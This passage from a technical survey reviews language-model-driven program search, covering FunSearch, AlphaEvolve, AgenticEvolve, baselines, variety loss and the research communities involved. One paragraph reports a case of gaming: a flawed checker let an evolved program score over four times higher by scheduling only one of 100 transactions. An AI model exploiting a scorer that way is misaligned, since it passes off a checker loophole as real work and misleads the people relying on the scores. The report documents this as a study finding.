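FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 3, the lists 000, 111 and 222 cannot all belong, because each position adds up to 3. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n, and mathematicians know its size only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, far too many for a computer to try every combination.

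The user supplies a scorer, which returns the size of the cap set, and a skeleton, which is a short fixed program that builds the set. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that does not complete a forbidden triple. Only the `priority` function, which gives each list a number, evolves. The skeleton builds a valid cap set whatever those numbers are, so the search only has to make the set larger.

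Suppose `priority` gives every list 0, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking the lowest list in counting order. It ends up with all the lists made of 0s and 1s, which is eight lists for n = 3. The largest cap set has nine. A function that gives 1 to each list xyz in which z equals x² + y² modulo 3, and 0 to the others, reaches nine. A FunSearch prompt containing these two versions would look roughly like this:

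```python
def priority_v0(x, y, z):
    return 0

def priority_v1(x, y, z):
    return 1 if z == (x*x + y*y) % 3 else 0

def priority_v2(x, y, z):
```

The worse version comes first, and the model completes the last one. FunSearch repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one of several separate populations, called islands. They all start from the same simple program and evolve independently.
2. It picks two programs from that island. Programs with the same score on every test input form a cluster. FunSearch favours clusters with high scores, and shorter programs within a cluster.
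3. The language model writes a new function.
4. The scorer runs it on several inputs, such as different values of n. FunSearch discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid results, and adds the rest to the island.
5. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program of a surviving island.

The chance of picking a cluster with score s is proportional to e^(s/T). If T is 1, a cluster scoring 9 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 8, and if T is 0.5, it is about 7.4 times as likely. T falls as an island fills up and then returns to its starting value, so selection repeatedly becomes stricter and then loosens again. Romera-Paredes and colleagues relate the clusters to lexicase selection, which also uses the test cases separately.

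The model was Codey, a Google code model that the researchers did not train further. The search used around a million samples from it.

### What FunSearch found

For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists. The largest one known before had 496. A constant `priority` function gives 256. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

The other cap set result concerns how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c lists, the nth root of c is its average growth factor per dimension, and the upper limit of this root over all n is called the capacity. Mathematicians already knew that the capacity lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. The new set alone does not raise the lower bound, because the eighth root of 512 is only 2.181. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch evolved a `priority`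 function for building admissible sets that raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

The researchers then read the code and noticed a symmetry. The function treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They restricted the search to symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202. Part of the improvement therefore came from people reading a program. The symmetry also shows the effect of a prior, because FunSearch favours short programs and symmetric sets have shorter ones. Fewer than 1% of full-size admissible sets of this kind are symmetric, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one.

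FunSearch also improved on standard rules for bin packing, the problem of putting items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. The usual rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The evolved rules do this only if the item would nearly fill the bin, and otherwise leave a gap large enough for a later item. On one set of 100,000 items, Best Fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 0.03% more for FunSearch's rule.

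### What AlphaEvolve added

AlphaEvolve applies the same loop to much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list these differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators |
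| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results and written background |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |
| Effect of a stronger model | No benefit | Better results |

AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. The models usually returned a list of edits to an existing program instead of a complete new one.

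AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's procedure the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because the procedure also works on blocks. For 1,024×1,024 matrices it can be applied at five levels, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

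AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, which then found this procedure, whereas FunSearch's functions build the solution themselves. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works better for symmetric solutions and that an evolved search works better for the others. They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

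### A score as the specification

The specification in both systems is a scoring function, which takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers. Input-output examples can be turned into such a function by counting how many a program reproduces, much as PushGP does. The reverse is not possible here, because nobody knew the correct output for n = 8. No program is consistent in the sense used for FlashFill either, since a higher score may always be possible, so the search has no natural end.

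According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's users write a description of the problem and an initial program in addition to the scoring function. The description only helps the model propose changes, and the score determines which programs survive. Writing a good scoring function is also hard. Experts using AlphaEvolve spent months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions.

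If the scoring function has a mistake, the search can return a program that scores well only because of it. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a program had to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as early as possible. The checker did not verify that the schedule included every transaction. The highest-scoring program scheduled only one, and its score was more than four times any earlier score.

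FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are evidence of convergence in method because they combine populations and selection from genetic programming with a language model's ability to write code. They provide little evidence of convergence in task, because neither system's results come from a benchmark that FlashFill, cvc5 or PushGP had been tested on.

### Loss of variety

Evolutionary search needs a supply of different programs, and a language model may keep writing the same ones. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this without scoring the programs. They gave a model a program that steers an agent around a grid and asked it to change the program, then to change the new version, and so on for 300 steps. In each chain of versions, they counted the different programs and the different program structures. For example, changing "if there is a wall ahead, turn left"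 to "if there is a wall ahead, turn right" gives a new program with the same structure.

They tried 50 wordings of the request. The table shows three of them, used with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, beside the random mutation of genetic programming, with averages per chain:

| Mutation | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of part of the program | about 270 | 143 |
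| "includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Most wordings gave results like the last two. In 87% of the 150 chains in the main experiment, the model produced fewer than 20 structures, so more than 93% of its changes returned to a structure it had already used. Results also varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes never leaving its first structure and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reaching up to 225. Gurkan and colleagues used a single small language. Because they accepted every change, their result describes the language model alone, without the islands and clusters meant to preserve variety in a complete system.

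Repetition also occurs in complete systems. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run. The most common edit was changing a number, but larger changes, such as a new overall structure, were more likely to raise the score. Each run had 100 steps, but the best program was typically four to six changes away from the starting program, so most steps produced programs that played no part in the final result.

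*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent near-copies by asking the model for several distinct programs at once. The system asks for more when an island stops improving and fewer when it improves steadily. Producing several offspring at a time and adjusting their number are both older ideas from evolutionary computation.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to evolution is to give the model the same prompt many times and keep the best program. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares the two methods on an admissible set in 15 dimensions whose full size is 3,003. According to its supplement, FunSearch found the full set in two of five runs, and repeated sampling found it in none. That difference would arise by chance about 22% of the time if the methods were equally good, but FunSearch's sets were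 also larger on average. Random mutations in place of the language model did worse still, never coming within 240 of the full size even after more than 50 million programs. Removing either the evolution or the language model therefore made the results worse, so FunSearch passes the opening section's test for a real hybrid.

Later comparisons with stronger models are less favourable to evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. One method samples repeatedly from the model, and the other repeatedly shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores.

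| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Random earlier programs in the prompt | 4 | 2 | 3 |

How people formulated a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. But Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. AlphaEvolve did much better than all three on another problem, finding 593 points where they found at most 438, probably with a much larger budget.

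Relying on single runs is a serious weakness, because a comparison based on one run can be misleading about which system is best. Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX had the worst average result for a single run but the best result when they kept the best of each system's 40 runs.

In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran each method three times on 40 programming contest problems in which a better program earns a higher score. They gave every method 600,000 Claude Sonnet 4.6 tokens per problem, counting calls that produced no program.

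| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, reimplemented | 27 | 1402 |
| Repeated sampling | 96 | 1426 |
| Revising one program at a time, with fresh starts | 54 | 1560 |

Evolution with an archive did no better than repeated sampling. Other programs from the archive took up almost half of each prompt, so each tested program used about 22,000 tokens, compared with about 6,000 for repeated sampling. The method with the best score showed the model the best program so far and its test results, asked for an improvement, and started again from the problem statement after six attempts. This is still evolution, with mutation and selection but a population of one. Selection and feedback therefore improved the results, but the archive did not help enough to justify the tokens it used. Doubling the tokens for ShinkaEvolve did not close the gap.

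A population seems to help more on some other problems. Tomasovic and Sekanina (2026), in *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation*, searched for small circuits that multiply numbers approximately. With equal numbers of model calls, revising a single circuit did worst and kept producing almost identical designs. Evolving a population of circuits together with the prompts did better and improved on some circuits that classical genetic programming had needed a lot of computation to produce. But the single-circuit method also used one fixed prompt, so the gain may not come from the population.

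### AgenticEvolve: the model designs the experiments

In the systems described so far, the model is given programs and their scores and writes the next program without running anything. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of each island. The agent can write and run its own experiments, up to ten before each program it submits for scoring. It keeps one conversation throughout the run, so it can refer back to everything it has tried.

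One of the tests was bin packing, the problem on which FunSearch had beaten Best Fit. Each bin held 150 units, and the items were between 20 and 100 units. The agent first generated its own items, ran Best Fit on them, and measured where space was wasted. Bins left with fewer than 20 units, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated how much space a bin would end up wasting, given the space it had left. A bin with fewer than 20 units left wastes all of them, and a bin with more than 20 left is expected to waste roughly 7 to 11 units.

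Suppose an item of 60 units can go into a bin with 75 units free or one with 100 free, and the expected waste is 9 units for any space of 40 units or more. Best Fit chooses the first bin and leaves 15 useless units, raising that bin's expected waste from 9 to 15. The agent's rule chooses the second bin, where 40 units remain and the expected waste stays at 9. It would choose a bin with 62 units free over either, because only 2 units would be lost. FunSearch's rules followed the same principle, but they came from trial and error over many programs, whereas the agent derived its rule from measurements.

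Peng and colleagues ran the system with three inexpensive models. They also ran a version whose agent could not experiment. On a standard set of items that no method had seen, the number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum by these amounts:

| Method | Excess |
|---|---|
| Best Fit | 5.8% |
| FunSearch's rule | 5.3% |
| OpenEvolve | 5.0–5.5% |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5.1–5.6% |
| AgenticEvolve | 2.9–4.1% |

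The system also recovered the right structure of 11 of 12 known equations from data, compared with six without experiments and one for PySR, a classical genetic programming tool. Each method had only one run per equation.

Like classical evolution, AgenticEvolve uses islands, an archive that holds the best program of each type, and migration, in which good programs from neighbouring islands appear in the agent's feedback. But its agent chooses which program to build on, whereas classical evolution draws parents at random with a bias towards high scores. The agent also decides what to change and when to submit, and it can ignore the migrants. It read about a quarter of those offered. Of the 215 submissions that followed a look at another island's program, 169 improved their own island's best score and 29 improved the best score of the whole run.

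Peng and colleagues did not run a version without islands or migration, so these counts do not establish that either helps. The version without experiments did about as well as OpenEvolve, which suggests that an agent loses little by choosing its own parents instead of following a programmed selection rule. The large gain came from the experiments, which have no counterpart in PushGP's loop of mutation and selection. Peng and colleagues leave open how much of the evolutionary structure such an agent needs.

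## Researchers, venues and benchmarks: whether two communities became one

Matej Balog and Sebastian Nowozin worked together on DeepCoder and, nine years later, on AlphaEvolve. Several other researchers have also moved from systems that learn from examples to language models that write code. Author lists, conference programmes and benchmark results give a rough indication of whether the two communities merged or only a few people moved between them.

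### People who worked on both

| Researcher | Synthesis from examples | Language models that write code |
|---|---|---|
| Matej Balog | DeepCoder (2016) | FunSearch (2023), AlphaEvolve (2025) |
| Pushmeet Kohli | RobustFill (2017) | AlphaCode (2022), FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| Kevin Ellis | DreamCoder (2020), CrossBeam (2022), LambdaBeam (2023) | Fine-tuned models, with Wen-Ding Li (2024) |
| Sumit Gulwani | FlashFill (2011), FlashMeta (2015) | GPT-3 inside PROSE (2021), SymLLM (2025) |
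| Shraddha Barke | Probe (2020) | HYSYNTH (2024) |
| Maxwell Nye | DreamCoder | MBPP (2021) |
| Augustus Odena | BUSTLE (2020) | MBPP |
| Charles Sutton | BUSTLE, CrossBeam, LambdaBeam | MBPP |

Three of MBPP's 11 authors also worked on synthesis from examples, so one of the first code benchmarks for language models came partly from people who knew that tradition well.

Balog's early and late systems have a similar outline, with a network making suggestions and a search testing them.

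Ellis's career includes a clearer case of replacement. He and Li both worked on LambdaBeam, and a year later they fine-tuned a language model that beat it. Ellis kept using symbolic structure, though. His group built PoE-World (2025) to model Atari games, as described on Ndea's *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast about program synthesis papers. The system combines many small programs, each expressing one causal rule, such as that the player falls when nothing is underfoot. It learns from a few demonstrations how much weight to give each rule.

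Gulwani's group combined the two approaches as early as 2021, the year Codex was released. Gust Verbruggen, Vu Le and Gulwani kept PROSE's backward search but added operators that query GPT-3 for knowledge that is not in the cells. To turn "Lee, Paris" into "Lee (France)", for example, the search can produce the name and brackets and use GPT-3 only for the country. The system delays its calls to GPT-3 and ranks programs to keep those calls few.

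By 2025 the group had reversed the arrangement, so that the language model wrote the program and ideas from search determined what went into its next prompt. SymLLM, which breaks up failed attempts, works this way. So does a method that Verbruggen and Mukul Singh presented at a seminar on inductive programming, the learning of programs from incomplete specifications. Schmid, Verbruggen and Niemann record the talk in *Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming*. In this method, the model proposes single lines of Python, the computer runs each on the examples, and the results go back into the prompt beside the lines. The model can then build on promising lines and drop the others.

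The table lists only people who crossed, so it cannot show how common crossing is. Nearly everyone in it began with synthesis and took up language models later, which suggests that most crossing went in that direction. Sutton is a partial exception, because CrossBeam and LambdaBeam came after MBPP.

### Where they publish

FlashFill appeared at POPL, FlashMeta at OOPSLA and DreamCoder at PLDI, all programming-language conferences. DeepCoder, RobustFill, CrossBeam and LambdaBeam also search for programs that fit examples, but they went to the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Work on synthesis from examples was therefore already appearing at both kinds of conference before Codex, which was released as a preprint. AlphaCode later appeared in *Science* and FunSearch in *Nature*, both general science journals.

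Since then, synthesis researchers have published more often at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Barke and colleagues presented Probe at OOPSLA, then presented HYSYNTH, which builds on it, at NeurIPS. Gulwani's group has published at EMNLP and ICLR. Programming-language and verification conferences have also accepted work on language models, including the study by Li, Parsert and Polgreen that combined GPT-3.5 with enumeration.

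Genetic programming researchers have stayed more separate. PSB1, PSB2, the first comparison with Copilot and the experiment with Codex and a repair loop all appeared at GECCO, the evolutionary computation conference. Even the papers on language models reach mostly other evolutionary researchers. Inductive logic programming researchers, by contrast, have long published in machine-learning and general AI venues, such as the journal *Machine Learning*, where the Popper paper appeared.

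Sobania and colleagues give the best available count of papers using any one benchmark. Of the 54 papers in the survey they used, 30 reported successes on PSB1 with stack-based systems such as PushGP, 11 with grammar-guided systems and four with linear genetic programming, which operates on registers. In 2021 they found only two papers with results on PSB2. They say researchers had mainly used both suites to compare genetic programming systems with each other. The survey covers only evolutionary methods, so it doesn't show how often researchers outside that field used PSB1.

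We found no citation analysis of the two traditions and no comparable count of papers that combine genetic programming with language models. Individual papers do cite work from the other tradition. Khan and colleagues, from the search side, cite Codex and MBPP alongside 1980 work on logical specifications, and the Codex paper cites early synthesis research. But a few citations in an introduction can be a courtesy, and they are weak evidence that one group uses the other's methods.

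The seventh inductive programming seminar, in a series that began in 2013, met from 30 November to 5 December 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Its participants came from machine learning, cognitive science, formal methods and programming languages. Eight of the 15 talks used or tested language models, or dealt with teaching people to use them, partly because the organisers had chosen language models as the focus. Microsoft and the engineering company ABB supplied speakers, but none of the talks came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

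### Which benchmarks they share

The table names systems from each approach with well-known results on six groups of benchmarks. A dash means that there is no prominent result.

| Benchmark | Who created it | Symbolic search | Genetic programming | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyGuS competition problems | Synthesis researchers | CVC4, cvc5 | – | GPT-3.5 |
| PSB1 and PSB2 | Genetic programming researchers | – | PushGP | Copilot, GPT-4o |
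| Popper's suite | Logic programming researchers | Popper | – | ALBI |
| HumanEval and MBPP | OpenAI and Google | – | – | Codex and its successors |
| ARC-AGI | François Chollet | AlexNot | Language-model programs evolved by a genetic algorithm | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| SWE-bench and its successors | Researchers on language models | – | – | All leading models |

Language models have entries in every row, but the older methods have none on the benchmarks made for language models. This is partly because a synthesizer that needs examples or a formula cannot use a software issue written in English as its specification.

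The first three rows also don't show who ran the tests. Most of the people who tried language models on the older benchmarks already knew those benchmarks, such as Sobania's group, which used PSB1 and PSB2. Companies releasing a new model usually report software engineering scores but not scores on the synthesis suites. ARC-AGI is the exception, since synthesis researchers and model developers both compete on it.

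A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered many classical benchmarks "effectively saturated", including those with list, text and grid tasks. Models can solve them through strong statistical priors or by using enough computation for reasoning and revision. The description fits Popper's suite but fits ARC-AGI-2 less well, because the best systems still failed nearly half of its tasks a few weeks after the seminar.

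The group wanted new tests of how symbolic methods, learned models and users work together. Gulwani and his colleagues at Microsoft built ConDABench, which tests part of this. In its 1,420 tasks, an assistant must reproduce the main results of published data journalism from uncleaned data, while another agent plays the user and answers the assistant's questions. The makers of FlashFill now build benchmarks that test how language-model assistants handle the ambiguity FlashFill had to resolve from a few examples.

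### Are the older methods still needed?

Synthesis researchers often ask whether language models have made older methods unnecessary, but they seldom assert it. Li and Ellis, Egolf and colleagues, and Fijalkow (2026) have each put the question in a title, Fijalkow in the POPL tutorial *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models?* Sobania and colleagues come closest to saying yes, though only for genetic programming. After first comparing it with Copilot, they judged it "not yet mature enough" for practical software development because it needs many hand-labelled examples, runs slowly and produces bloated code. They still advised fellow researchers to fix these faults.

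The Dagstuhl participants generally agreed that inductive programming "is not solved". They thought the main difficulty was generating reliable programs that people can understand. Emanuel Kitzelmann's talk gave an example using Igor2, a system that builds recursive functions from examples. The task was to swap two elements of a list at given positions without library functions, and ChatGPT 5.1 still struggled with it. One task is weak evidence, and language models have improved since.

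Most stated positions favour hybrids. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, treats them as a research area of their own, in which symbolic search and neural training methods together produce a program. Another Dagstuhl working group expected progress from using language models to guide symbolic search, which would combine the models' common sense with the ability of enumeration to find unfamiliar programs.

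The same working group pointed out that "neuro-symbolic program induction" has two meanings. Researchers who advocate hybrids can therefore mean different things. In the first sense, a neural network helps to find an ordinary program, as in DreamCoder. In the second, the finished program contains a neural network. For example, a self-driving car's rule for stopping at a red light is easy to write in code, but recognising that the light is red is better left to a network.

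Case and Danger, who built the purely symbolic system AlexNot, write that they do not want their field to return to purely symbolic AI. They favour combining symbolic and learned methods, and argue that adding more symbolic reasoning would make AI cheaper and easier to inspect.

Fijalkow, who leads a program synthesis team at LaBRI, a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux, argues for correctness guarantees. He says that programming-language researchers have often put guarantees ahead of scale. Language models write code fluently but often without guarantees. He concludes that program semantics, type theory and static analysis, which examines code without running it, matter more than before.

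The strictest form of guarantee comes from deductive synthesis, which extracts a program from a proof. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews the field, illustrate it with a function that checks whether a number n is at most as large as every element of a list. The proof goes through the list by induction:

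1. If the list is empty, the claim is true, so the program returns true.
2. Otherwise, let h be the first element. If n is greater than h, the claim is false, so the program returns false.
3. If n is at most h, the claim depends only on the rest of the list, so the program calls itself on the rest.

Each step of the proof becomes a line of the program, and the program needs no testing against the specification. But a complete specification can be as hard to write as the code.

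Fijalkow's argument is a better reason to keep symbolic checkers than to keep symbolic search, because Z3 can usually check a language model's program as well as it can check a synthesizer's. He wants to bridge the two traditions, so he does not use guarantees as a reason to keep them apart.

### Ndea

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started the company Ndea on the premise that the two traditions belong together. They had already argued for combining them in October 2024, in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, where they wrote that deep learning would not be enough to win their contest (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). Ndea launched in January 2025 (The Decoder, *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*). Start-up investor Y Combinator lists the company's first goal as merging deep learning with program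 synthesis and its size as 15 people (Y Combinator, *Ndea*).

In its founding statement, reproduced on the job board Zero G Talent, Ndea compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. It says that every leading AI laboratory has begun to explore program synthesis but that most consider it a small component of what they need. Ndea considers program synthesis and deep learning "equally important".

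Ndea has hired from the search tradition. Céline Hocquette, who led the experiment in which people chose examples for Popper and other systems, took her doctorate under Stephen Muggleton, the founder of inductive logic programming. In her recruitment message, *Research Positions in Program Synthesis at Ndea* (2026), she describes the company's work as "symbolic program synthesis" and says it includes ARC. She advertised one post for an expert in symbolic reasoning and one for someone to guide the search with deep learning.

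In April 2026 Ndea posted a quotation that went further, describing the aim as "An alternative to Deep Learning itself" and naming the method "Symbolic Descent". The name refers to gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Programs can't be adjusted in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a multiplication sign. According to a machine-written interview summary published by Summify, Chollet said the method would look for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. AlexNot's scoring follows the same principle. Chollet expects such models to need less training data and cost less to run.

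The summary also says that by program synthesis Chollet does not mean code generation or coding agents. In the ARC-AGI results of December 2026, Frieder's high-scoring entry had a language model write and test programs. Its score supports the idea that programs help, but by Chollet's definition the method is code generation, and Ndea is trying to build something else.

Ndea has published a podcast and job advertisements, but no system or benchmark score from the company is publicly known. Little can be inferred from its absence from the ARC Prize rankings, since its founders also set up the contest. For now, Ndea is evidence that some researchers and investors believe in combining the traditions, but its method remains untested in public.
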